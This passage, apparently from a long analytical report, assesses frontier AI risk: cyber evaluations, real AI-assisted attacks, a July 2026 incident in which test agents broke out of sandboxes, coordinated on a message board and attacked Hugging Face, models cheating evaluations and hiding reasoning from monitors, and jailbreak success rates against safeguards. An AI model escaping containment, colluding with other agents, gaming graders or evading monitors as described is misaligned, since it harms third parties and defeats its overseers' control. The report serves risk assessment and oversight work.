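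There is less evidence for the second Critical condition. CyScenarioBench comes closest to testing it, because it covers whole attacks, including planning and recovery, but a model can succeed there without devising a new strategy or attacking a hardened target. OpenAI needed only one condition to be met, and the Critical rating seems right for a model this far ahead of its predecessor. There is very good evidence that Astra is much more dangerous than Sol, but less that it can break into many hardened critical systems.

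### Networks without defenders

After using a flaw to get into a network, an attacker still has to move through it and reach something valuable. To test this, AISI built the 32-step simulated attack mentioned earlier, which runs from first reconnaissance to complete takeover of a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a multi-step cyber simulation, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could solve before April 2025. It failed a second simulation, centred on industrial equipment, but got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so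 the result showed little about its skill with industrial systems.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on the first network could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for finishing the second, which no earlier model had done. A developer that tests an early version and ships a later one may therefore be relying on an out-of-date result.

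Some sceptics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's results partly support this, since GPT-5.5 also finished the first network in 3 of 10 attempts. But a second model with similar abilities doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerated those of Mythos Preview.

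Both simulated networks were small and undefended, and the attacker started inside. No security staff watched for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once given network access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The evidence seems to support this conclusion but nothing stronger. This kind of test can show that a model is able to sustain a plan over dozens of steps, and it can rank models until the best ones complete every run. It can't distinguish a stealthy attacker from an easily detected one, because no one is monitoring the network.

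This gap exists across most of the field. *StealthBench* (2026) was designed to measure stealth because, it says, existing benchmarks "measure what agents achieve" and neglect how they do it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another developer's model, calls capture-the-flag challenges at best a proxy for real operations, which are less neatly defined and face active defenders. Evasion was also the only area in Irregular's tests where Astra barely improved on Sol. If that pattern holds, scores from undefended networks will increasingly overstate what a model could do to a company that actively defends its network.

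Researchers have begun to add defenders to cyber evaluations. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, AI agents protected the simulated networks and responded to intrusions as they happened, which cut the attackers' success rate to between 0 and 55%, depending on the scenario. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested models against a defended network and checked their progress in the security logs. The Next Web reports in *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* that only Claude Mythos gained full control of the network. Booz Allen gave the models no supporting software, so a real attacker might well do better.

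Neither result transfers directly to real networks, because defenders vary even more than attackers do. A bank may have staff monitoring its network all night, while a dentist's office may keep a password on a sticky note. A result from a defended network means little unless the tester states what kind of defender the test represents, just as an uplift figure means little without a baseline.

AISI also tracks how quickly models improve by estimating the length of task (measured in an expert's working time) that they complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which would mean almost a sixfold increase in a year, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The estimate is less reliable for the longest tasks, because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours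 or more, and these two models solved nearly all of them.

High scores also need to be checked for cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds an unintended shortcut shows some skill, but perhaps not the skill the test was meant to measure.

### What attackers have done with AI

Anthropic's threat report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It measures uplift as speed, scale and depth. Depth is vaguer than the other two, but it roughly means how far AI lets an attacker get into unfamiliar systems and specialised work.

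Several of the cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that programmers had left there. In another operation, the attackers used a developer's stolen key to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An affiliate broke into a software company and took the data of about 200 of its business customers. The affiliate then collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

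In a second case, in the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist targeted European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, using stolen keys to run Claude at other people's expense. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked and took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data, including information about party donors and members. The activist's agents took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions. The activist also used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented WordPress flaw, and the exploit worked on at least four websites.

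One activist broke into 14 organisations, but this doesn't measure uplift as the biology trials do, because nobody knows how many the activist would have broken into without AI. Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That is plausible, and its investigators have seen a lot of attacks. But the company chose its most notable cases and warns that they aren't typical. It also can't see what attackers do with other developers' models, or what they did with Claude without getting caught.

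Of the pathways that developers test, these attacks mostly fit the High level much better than the Critical one. The attackers relied on stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and phishing, and Anthropic found no operation that depended on an entirely new technique. But AI made attacks take less effort. In the expected-harm formula used earlier, this raised the number of attempts and added victims who had not been worth the trouble before.

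Two groups of suspected spies used AI in ways closer to what the newer tests measure. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, had Claude search network equipment for flaws around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Astra did similar work against harder targets in OpenAI's expert-led tests. A Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products could detect its malicious software and rebuild the software until the products no longer detected it. Tests on networks without defenders don't measure this kind of evasion.

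OpenAI's worst scenarios for Astra are an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of the international financial system that costs billions. None of Anthropic's cyber cases reached that scale. This is only mildly reassuring, because the attackers used Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and Astra had not yet been released.

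Both Critical conditions require a model to work with little or no human direction. Yet Anthropic notes that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins, and that people still chose the targets and decided how to profit from them. Autonomy makes attacks cheaper and faster but doesn't determine how severe each one is. A model that fell short of Critical because it needed an occasional hint could still do enormous damage if its user could provide one.

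Developers have good reason to aim their newest tests at the hardest targets, because a model could do something there that no criminal can do today. But the harm observed so far comes from large numbers of ordinary attacks, and the tests OpenAI once used for the High level are too easy to measure it. A better test might give one moderately skilled person a model and 50 simulated companies, some with alert security staff and some with none, and count how many the person could rob in a week before anyone noticed.

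## How are harms assessed that begin with the model itself?

Every attack in Anthropic's threat report had a person behind it, but a model can also do harm when all its users mean well. Developers have to assess that risk differently. For misuse, a developer can assume that some user wants the worst outcome, so it mostly needs to know what the model can do. When no user is malicious, it also needs to know the model's propensity, meaning what the model tends to do. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argue that policymakers should ask what a highly capable model will do when given a difficult goal and some autonomy, not just what an attacker could ask of it.

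Propensity is harder to measure than capability. Breaking into a browser once is enough to show that a model can do it, but propensity is a rate that can change with the instructions, the tools and the difficulty of the task. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues ran high-stakes simulations in which frontier models, working as agents, covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These simulations show that models sometimes behave this way, but they don't measure how often models would do so in ordinary work.

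The risk also starts before release. Anthropic first used Claude Opus 4.6 internally for research, model training, security and safeguards, sometimes without a human operator. In its February 2026 risk report, the company considered serious sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with very little human oversight.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic had an internal model, "Model 2", that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and not planned for release. An assessment that covered only released models would have missed it. At first, Anthropic used Model 2 only in parts of the company with better controls. But as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic's reviews before wide internal use are short and draw mostly on tests of earlier versions of a model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report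 (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI models used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, without being told to, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was using ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of several models. An unreleased research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for most of the activity. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses in its products so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. It relied on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

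The sandboxes shared an internal server that supplied software packages. Agents found that they could leave messages for one another there and use flaws in the server to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI detected this on July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

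The counts are approximate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The agents were trying to pass their test. It included 198 tasks, more than a fifth of the total, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these had no solution. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among these 198. Many agents already had the right answer by cheating, but believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI says the search for solutions online was a main cause of the attack, while METR concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They gained nothing either way, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had found their answers.

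Some agents read the message board, judged the activity unethical and left. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, but proceeded after another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Since one model drove most of the activity, its copies probably behaved very differently depending on what they had just read.

OpenAI had assessed what the models could do, but not whether they would attack the systems around the test, and it built a test for that only afterwards. The company had also tested its sandbox, but the sandbox ran on software that might contain unknown flaws, and it held models that were being tested on their skill at finding such flaws. OpenAI monitored many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these evaluations. When it later examined one of the research model's training runs, it found that training had rewarded attempts to probe the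 surrounding systems, and that these attempts had become more common as the run went on.

OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and getting onto the internet. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the package server to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests. The staff handling the outage did not understand the significance of the message board. A better propensity test might have helped, but so might a rule that treated agents secretly working together as a reason to stop.

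OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It is also isolating its sandboxes more thoroughly, setting clearer rules about who can stop a run, and training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken.

### What a clean test result can prove

OpenAI turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into "honeypot" tests, in which a model can either work on its task or go after tempting but off-limits targets in the security systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests. GPT-6 Astra never tried, and still solved some of the tasks legitimately. Astra is better at hacking than Sol, so the propensity to go after off-limits targets fell as capability rose.

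The 56% is strong evidence about Sol under those conditions, but it isn't the rate customers would see. In a related test, OpenAI found that the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. A propensity figure, including Astra's zero, therefore describes a model in a particular setting, and OpenAI says the same about these figures.

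How much a result of zero shows also depends on the number of tests. If a model does nothing wrong in 100 independent tests, its true rate of bad behaviour could still be as high as about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean tests. OpenAI announced the percentages without saying how many tests it had run. The number matters because a small set of tests can miss rare behaviour that shows up when many agents run. METR reports that OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 20 of every 20,000 agents would go off-limits, and a single agent started the message board that some 1,200 ended up using.

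Astra may also have learned to avoid only one kind of mistake. OpenAI had applied lessons from the incident to its safety work on the model, then used the same incident to design the test. This is a sensible way to check whether the fix worked, but a poor way to find other problems. In a different test, where an automatic reviewer had just blocked an action during ordinary office work, Astra never tried to get around the refusal, which suggests that the improvement extends beyond hacking exercises. However, the dots agents that run on Astra overstepped the scope of their tasks in up to a fifth of samples, though never severely.

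Testers also can't be sure that a model treats a staged setting as it would a real one. Anthropic reports that in one of its own incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was acting on the real internet. Astra seems much less likely than Sol to repeat the July attack in similar conditions. The test provides weaker evidence about long projects, groups of agents or temptations that nobody thought to include.

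### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

No developer can test every setting, so Anthropic tries to support its judgement with a long written argument. Its August 2026 report defines misalignment as processing inside a model that could affect the output and that a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. The report covers eight pathways to catastrophe, including a model that deliberately does poor safety research, plants flaws in code to help a later model, or copies itself to outside computers.

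The report divides the risk from these pathways into three parts. The first is misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think exists. The other two are severe kinds that it doesn't know about, which could be either *pervasive*, appearing across a broad range of situations, or *context-dependent*, appearing only in narrow ones. For each part, the calculation is:

risk = chance that the misalignment occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

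This formula is true by definition, as Mowshowitz notes, so everything depends on the claims about its terms.

Claim 1 is that the models probably can't do much in secret. Anthropic's tests suggest they are bad at working through complex problems without writing out their reasoning, at keeping their plans out of that reasoning, and at disguising what they do.

Claim 2 is that the misalignment Anthropic has already seen will do little catastrophic harm. Its models have cheated and broken rules, but apparently to finish their tasks rather than to pursue a larger goal.

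Claim 3 is that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Earlier models trained in similar ways showed no sign of it. When researchers deliberately trained models to be pervasively misaligned, the misalignment was easy to notice. Anthropic also thinks that such misalignment would probably show up before deployment.

Claim 4, in which Anthropic has less confidence, is that unknown context-dependent misalignment would also cause little expected harm. It would be harder to find, but a model would have to get many things right to turn it into a catastrophe. Mowshowitz objects that the misalignment could appear only when the model is confident nobody is testing it. This is a serious objection, because such misalignment could be common in real use without appearing in any test.

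Claims 5 and 6 cover what happens if the model is misaligned anyway. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would need many attempts to do catastrophic harm, and that staff would probably catch at least one and could then intervene. It considers this likely for known and context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" for pervasive misalignment. Mowshowitz rejects even "somewhat likely", because pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about must already have escaped Anthropic's checks.

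The last two claims set the argument's scope. Claim 7 is that considering the eight pathways is enough, and Claim 8 is that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

Claim 1 is the most important because Claims 2 to 6 all rely partly on Anthropic not having seen something, which is reassuring only if its models can't hide it. Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, and that it might have misjudged its models' covert abilities.

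An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that, if models can't hide, there is a 2% chance of a severe unknown fault and a 10% chance that staff fail to stop it, so the risk of catastrophe is 0.2%. If models can hide, suppose these chances rise to 20% and 90%, so the risk is 18%. If Anthropic is 95% sure that its models can't hide, the overall risk is about 1.1%. More than four-fifths of that comes from the 5% chance that Claim 1 is wrong, so better evidence for Claim 1 would help more than better evidence for any other claim.

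### Why the rating rose from very low to low

Anthropic's risk ratings have risen over time. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk very low, but not fully negligible. The company kept nearly the same wording in February 2026. In April, with Claude Mythos Preview, it called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating to low.

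Anthropic attributed the August change to greater uncertainty after recent cybersecurity incidents, but still thought its arguments probably supported "very low". The Hugging Face incident weakened part of the case for Claim 3. OpenAI had not set out to make a misaligned model, yet hundreds of its agents joined an attack.

Mowshowitz thinks "very low" would not have made sense even without this uncertainty, because Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberate tampering as low, and a total can't be lower than one of its parts. He is inclined to call the overall risk medium. Without agreed definitions of these words, it is hard to say who is right, but his point about Claim 8 seems correct.

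The scope of the assessment also narrowed between February and August. In February, Anthropic counted harm that a model caused inadvertently, including innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The August version leaves out honest mistakes and careless code. Mowshowitz argues that much of the damage at OpenAI, including corruption of the training process, was incidental, and that a threat model built around intentional harm could miss it. Developers can reasonably treat carelessness as a separate problem, but they still have to assess it.

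METR (2026) reviewed an earlier form of Anthropic's argument, the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic shared unredacted. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

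That last piece of evidence is useful, but it isn't available when a developer decides whether to release a model, and it will never be available for a model that stays inside the company, like Model 2. Weeks without an incident are also weak evidence against a fault that appears only in rare situations, or sabotage that would do its damage later.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Automated AI research could make every other risk on the list arrive sooner. About seven months passed between OpenAI's first High rating in cybersecurity and its Critical rating of Astra. The gap would have been three and a half months if progress had been twice as fast, and about six weeks if it had been five times as fast. OpenAI took more than three weeks to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to concluding that it was, and an assessment of that length would have taken up more than half of the six weeks.

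Anthropic also worries about who would control the results. A country or company with a lead in AI research could use that lead to gain a lasting advantage in science and war. And if misaligned models were doing much of the research, they could influence how developers build later models.

The three leading developers define their thresholds differently. Google's are from the September 2025 edition of its framework.

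| Threshold | What it takes to reach it | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI Critical | An agent better than any human research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time, kept up for months | Progress in 2024 |
| Google, acceleration | Use of the model has substantially sped up AI progress | Historical rates |
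| Google, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The human team |
| Anthropic | Automation of AI research has doubled the pace of progress | The pace before AI sped it up |

Thresholds based on the pace of research are lagging indicators, because a company can't see any acceleration until its staff have worked with the model. Anthropic treats its own threshold as an early warning. The outcome it fears most is self-reinforcing progress that eventually brings, in a single year, the equivalent of a thousand to ten billion times more computing power. OpenAI's High level, which GPT-6.2 Astra has reached, is probably the easiest of these thresholds to reach.

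Developers used to judge models' research ability mainly with fixed tasks, such as making training code run faster, but the best models now do too well on many of them for the results to be informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this was true of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests by February 2026. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and concluded that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher and that the risk from automated R&D was very low.

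METR (2026) found this inadequate. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, METR said the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all the work itself. For example, a company where models did 80% of the work might progress dangerously fast while still needing all its researchers.

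METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because its own tests supported that conclusion and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. So Anthropic's rating was probably right, but the original report gave readers little reason to believe it.

The August assessment drew on more kinds of evidence. One test, CoBench, requires a model to find the underlying causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, which lowers that model's score more than the others' and probably exaggerates Model 2's lead over it. Diagnosing known problems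 is also only part of research, which includes deciding which problems are worth pursuing.

Anthropic also tracks an index of its models' general capability. The Mythos models were several months ahead of the earlier trend, but the company did not think AI assistance had caused the jump. The assessment depends heavily on that judgement, because the threshold counts only progress due to automation, and nobody can observe how fast the same researchers would have moved without AI. Research may also be getting harder, in which case AI could be doing a growing share of the work while the trend line stays straight.

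According to an article republished by Webull, Anthropic concluded that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and it rated the risk from automated research as low. Anthropic was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. METR had recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, and other evidence that could reveal acceleration earlier. A company could also give some teams a new model a month before others and compare their progress, which would measure the model's effect more directly than asking people how much faster they feel.

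## How do the findings determine which safeguards are applied?

A capability rating roughly determines how much protection a model needs, but the developer must still work out which safeguards would provide it. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must secure the weights of any model it rates High. It must also have safeguards against misuse ready before it releases a model rated High in biology or cybersecurity, and safeguards against misalignment ready before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had not specified safeguards for the Critical level when it wrote the framework in 2025, and it committed to halt further development of any Critical model until it had. When it began to suspect in August 2026 that Astra was Critical, it had only weeks to strengthen and test its protections, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release to do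 so.

### From pathway to safeguard

OpenAI chooses safeguards for each deployment in three steps. It first lists the plausible ways the harm could happen in that deployment. For each one, it then identifies safeguards that exist or that it should build. Finally, it decides how to measure whether each safeguard works and how well it must perform.

Suppose the harm is a criminal using Astra to write an attack on a browser. OpenAI could train the model to refuse, measure what share of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its refusals) it refuses, and require at least 90%, a figure invented for this example. OpenAI could also vet customers and measure how many accounts a tester can open before anyone notices. It has published many of Astra's scores but not the minimum scores it had set, and it keeps the full report on its safeguards internal, partly because the details could help attackers.

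OpenAI used to check its safeguards by rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model, but now calls that approach flawed. A model that refuses every question in a virology test will score zero, but this only shows that it refuses direct requests.

The threat model determines what counts as a failure. In biology, OpenAI thinks an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help with many steps, so it worries less about a single dangerous answer and relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow the whole effort. In cybersecurity, a user can split an attack into pieces that each look acceptable and spread them over several sessions, accounts and products, so OpenAI tries to assess the whole operation. It prioritizes jailbreaks that people could reuse widely, but also tracks one-off failures that would help with an important step.

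### Safeguards against malicious users

For each way a malicious user could cause severe harm, OpenAI wants to be able to claim at least one of three things: the user can't get the model to help, monitoring will catch him before the harm grows too large, or people who would do this don't have access. It uses all three kinds of safeguards for Astra.

The model's own refusals are the first safeguard. For accounts that seem risky, OpenAI can turn on a stricter boundary that makes Astra also refuse most dual-use cyber requests, those that could help either an attacker or a defender.

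Separate programs then check the conversation. A fast classifier detects content related to biology, chemistry or hacking and passes it to a slower reasoning model, which blocks high-risk answers. In some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors Astra's internal activity for patterns that suggest it is about to produce harmful content. If they appear, the system stops sending text to the user while another check determines whether the content is harmful.

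Finally, OpenAI reviews accounts that keep triggering these systems. It can monitor them more closely, block more of their requests, or suspend or ban them. A company that builds a product on Astra can give each user an identifier, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everyone else.

### Safeguards against a misaligned model

Vetting customers doesn't prevent harm that a model causes unprompted. OpenAI lists five claims that could show a model is safe enough in this respect: it can't carry out the harm on its own, it applies human values even in new situations, it reliably follows instructions that rule the harm out, people and AI monitors would stop it, or it lacks the permissions it would need. The first claim is hard to make for Astra, which broke into a hardened browser without guidance. OpenAI relies mainly on alignment training, with monitoring and restricted permissions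 as further protection.

Inside the company, OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra and monitors all work in which the model uses tools. The monitoring system alerts staff who can stop the work. Astra-based models must also pass alignment tests before anyone uses them internally, and staff get only limited use of them at first.

When customers use Astra, a monitor checks its actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before and between actions). If Astra seems to be going seriously beyond its instructions, the monitor can pause or end the conversation. But the monitor runs while Astra is working, so Astra could do something harmful before the monitor intervenes. Some customers also connect through programming interfaces that treat each request separately, so the monitor can raise an alert but can't follow the whole task or pause it.

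This kind of monitoring works only if a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors when told to try. Astra broke fewer rules than Sol in tests, so its alignment seems to have improved while one of the main ways of checking it got weaker. OpenAI says it needs methods that don't depend on the model's written reasoning.

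Restricted permissions are one such method. A model without internet access can't attack a website, however well it hides its intentions, as long as the barrier holds. OpenAI's barrier failed in the Hugging Face incident. Its framework suggests testing barriers with "canary evaluations", in which a model tries to break out of a simpler, weaker version of the real barrier. A model that fails probably can't escape the real barrier either, and a successful escape gives the company some warning.

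### Protecting the weights

Almost none of these safeguards apply to a stolen copy of the model's weights. In all three of its categories, OpenAI applies the same High security standard, which includes strict limits on staff access, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. Google instead recommends a security level for each capability, based on a scale developed by RAND.

Google's level 2+ builds on RAND's second security level by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Level 3 may add measures to stop any one person from accessing the weights alone, and level 4 may isolate the weights further and strengthen data-centre security.

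| Capability that the model has reached | Level | Google's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Some of these weapons are hard to defend against, so a leak could do great damage, but the people the model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Help with cyberattacks | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage, so the cost of more security is probably not justified |
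| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | The harm develops more slowly and society can defend itself |
| Substantially faster AI research | 3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models, but much of the speed-up comes from combining models with a company's workflows |
| Fully automated AI research | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more capable models, possibly with no effective defence against them |

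Google's security recommendations depend on who would want to steal the model, what they could do with it and whether anyone could respond in time. Google recommends more protection for models that can do AI research than for models that can help with weapons, because a stolen research model could lead to every other dangerous capability.

The reasoning is weakest for cyberattacks. Google accepts that states might want such a model, yet recommends a security level meant to stop less capable thieves. It counts on defenders adapting after a theft, but they may not know about it. The argument about weapons also has a gap, since a skilled thief could publish the weights, making them available to people who could not have stolen them. Google stresses that its recommendations will do little good unless the whole industry follows them. It may also accept less security for a model if similar ones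 are already public.

Securing the weights also doesn't stop distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the outputs of the first. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) treats this as a safety problem. The company combines model training, other safeguards, detection and enforcement to prevent it.

### Access for trusted users

Developers can avoid some of the conflict between safety and usefulness by giving different people different access. Organisations can apply for their teams to join Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, and individuals can verify their identity and request access. Members must also turn on extra account security to use the Daybreak Blue tier.

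Daybreak Blue greatly expands what people can do with Astra. OpenAI tested the model on writing proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorised mock attacks, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. But in a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue, so vetted users don't get an unrestricted model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a specialised model, introduced for Daybreak members in November, that the company trained to find flaws while staying within the limits researchers set.

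The biology programme centres on the GPT-Rosalind models. In June, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) limited access to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners with strong security and governance. According to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, access widened on September 11 to eligible organisations worldwide, which can also use new models in the series as they come out. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced that the company would sponsor access for academic laboratories, starting in October. The newest model, GPT-Rosalind-6, came out at the end of that month, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) again includes trust-based access among the safeguards.

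Anthropic also reserves its less restricted Mythos models for vetted users. The commentary *OpenAI's Week* contrasts Anthropic's Glasswing programme, which had 12 partners and $100 million in computing, with OpenAI's plan to verify the identities of thousands of users. Anthropic could watch a dozen partners closely, but thousands of defenders can repair far more software. Which approach is better depends on how many of those users turn out to be dishonest or careless, and nobody has published a figure.

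Vetting also makes trusted accounts worth stealing. The activist who attacked European political parties ran Claude on other people's keys. A stolen Daybreak Blue account would be much more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one. OpenAI includes compromised accounts in its threat model and keeps monitoring trusted users.

### How well safeguards hold up

In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests covered only the models, without the classifiers that customers' requests also pass through. Attacker models had written the prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected the earlier models to do badly. The gap therefore probably exaggerates how much safer Astra is. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to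 recognise a familiar style of attack.

A fixed set of prompts also can't adapt to the model under test, as a real attacker would. OpenAI ran automated searches for new jailbreaks, and one part of this work used about 200,000 GPU hours. The searches found new ways to get help with developing exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. Four outside companies also looked for jailbreaks that were broad enough, and left the model capable enough, to be serious, and found none.

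Gray Swan, a company that tests many developers' models, publishes more recent figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its researchers use jailbreak attacks, both single messages and longer conversations, to seek help with chemical and biological weapons. They report the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, the chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released a day later, it was 5.7% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have a 50% chance of breaking the safeguards at least once after about 50 attempts on OpenAI's model and 12 on Google's.

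Gray Swan also runs public competitions. In the one that ended on November 27, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke the models' safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of messages. Only 1,179 participants succeeded, and they averaged more than 130 breaks each. This suggests that success depends heavily on the person, and that people reuse methods that work.

The research group FAR.AI measures safeguards by what it costs to defeat them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. In Grok's weakest area, $24 was enough. Sol withstood the attacks even though it had refused only 59% of OpenAI's cyber prompts, perhaps because FAR.AI also had to get past Sol's classifiers. A price is easier to interpret than a percentage because it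 can be compared with what an attacker can probably spend.

These numbers can't be combined into one ranking because the testers used different attacks and counted different things. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, points out that the field has no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. Results can also go out of date quickly. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which describes a test of refusals in biology, scores changed from one day to the next, evidently because developers were adjusting their safeguards.

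### What a second layer adds

An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on whether two layers fail together. Suppose that Astra's refusals miss 8.5% of an attacker's attempts, as in OpenAI's test, and that a classifier behind them misses 10%, which is an invented figure. If the two fail independently, the share that gets through is:

0.085 × 0.10 = 0.0085, or 0.85%.

If the same prompts defeat both the model's refusals and the classifier, the classifier adds nothing and 8.5% of attempts get through. The real figure could be anywhere between 0.85% and 8.5%, or lower if the classifier is especially good at catching what the model misses. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely.

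Even 0.85% is not very reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is:

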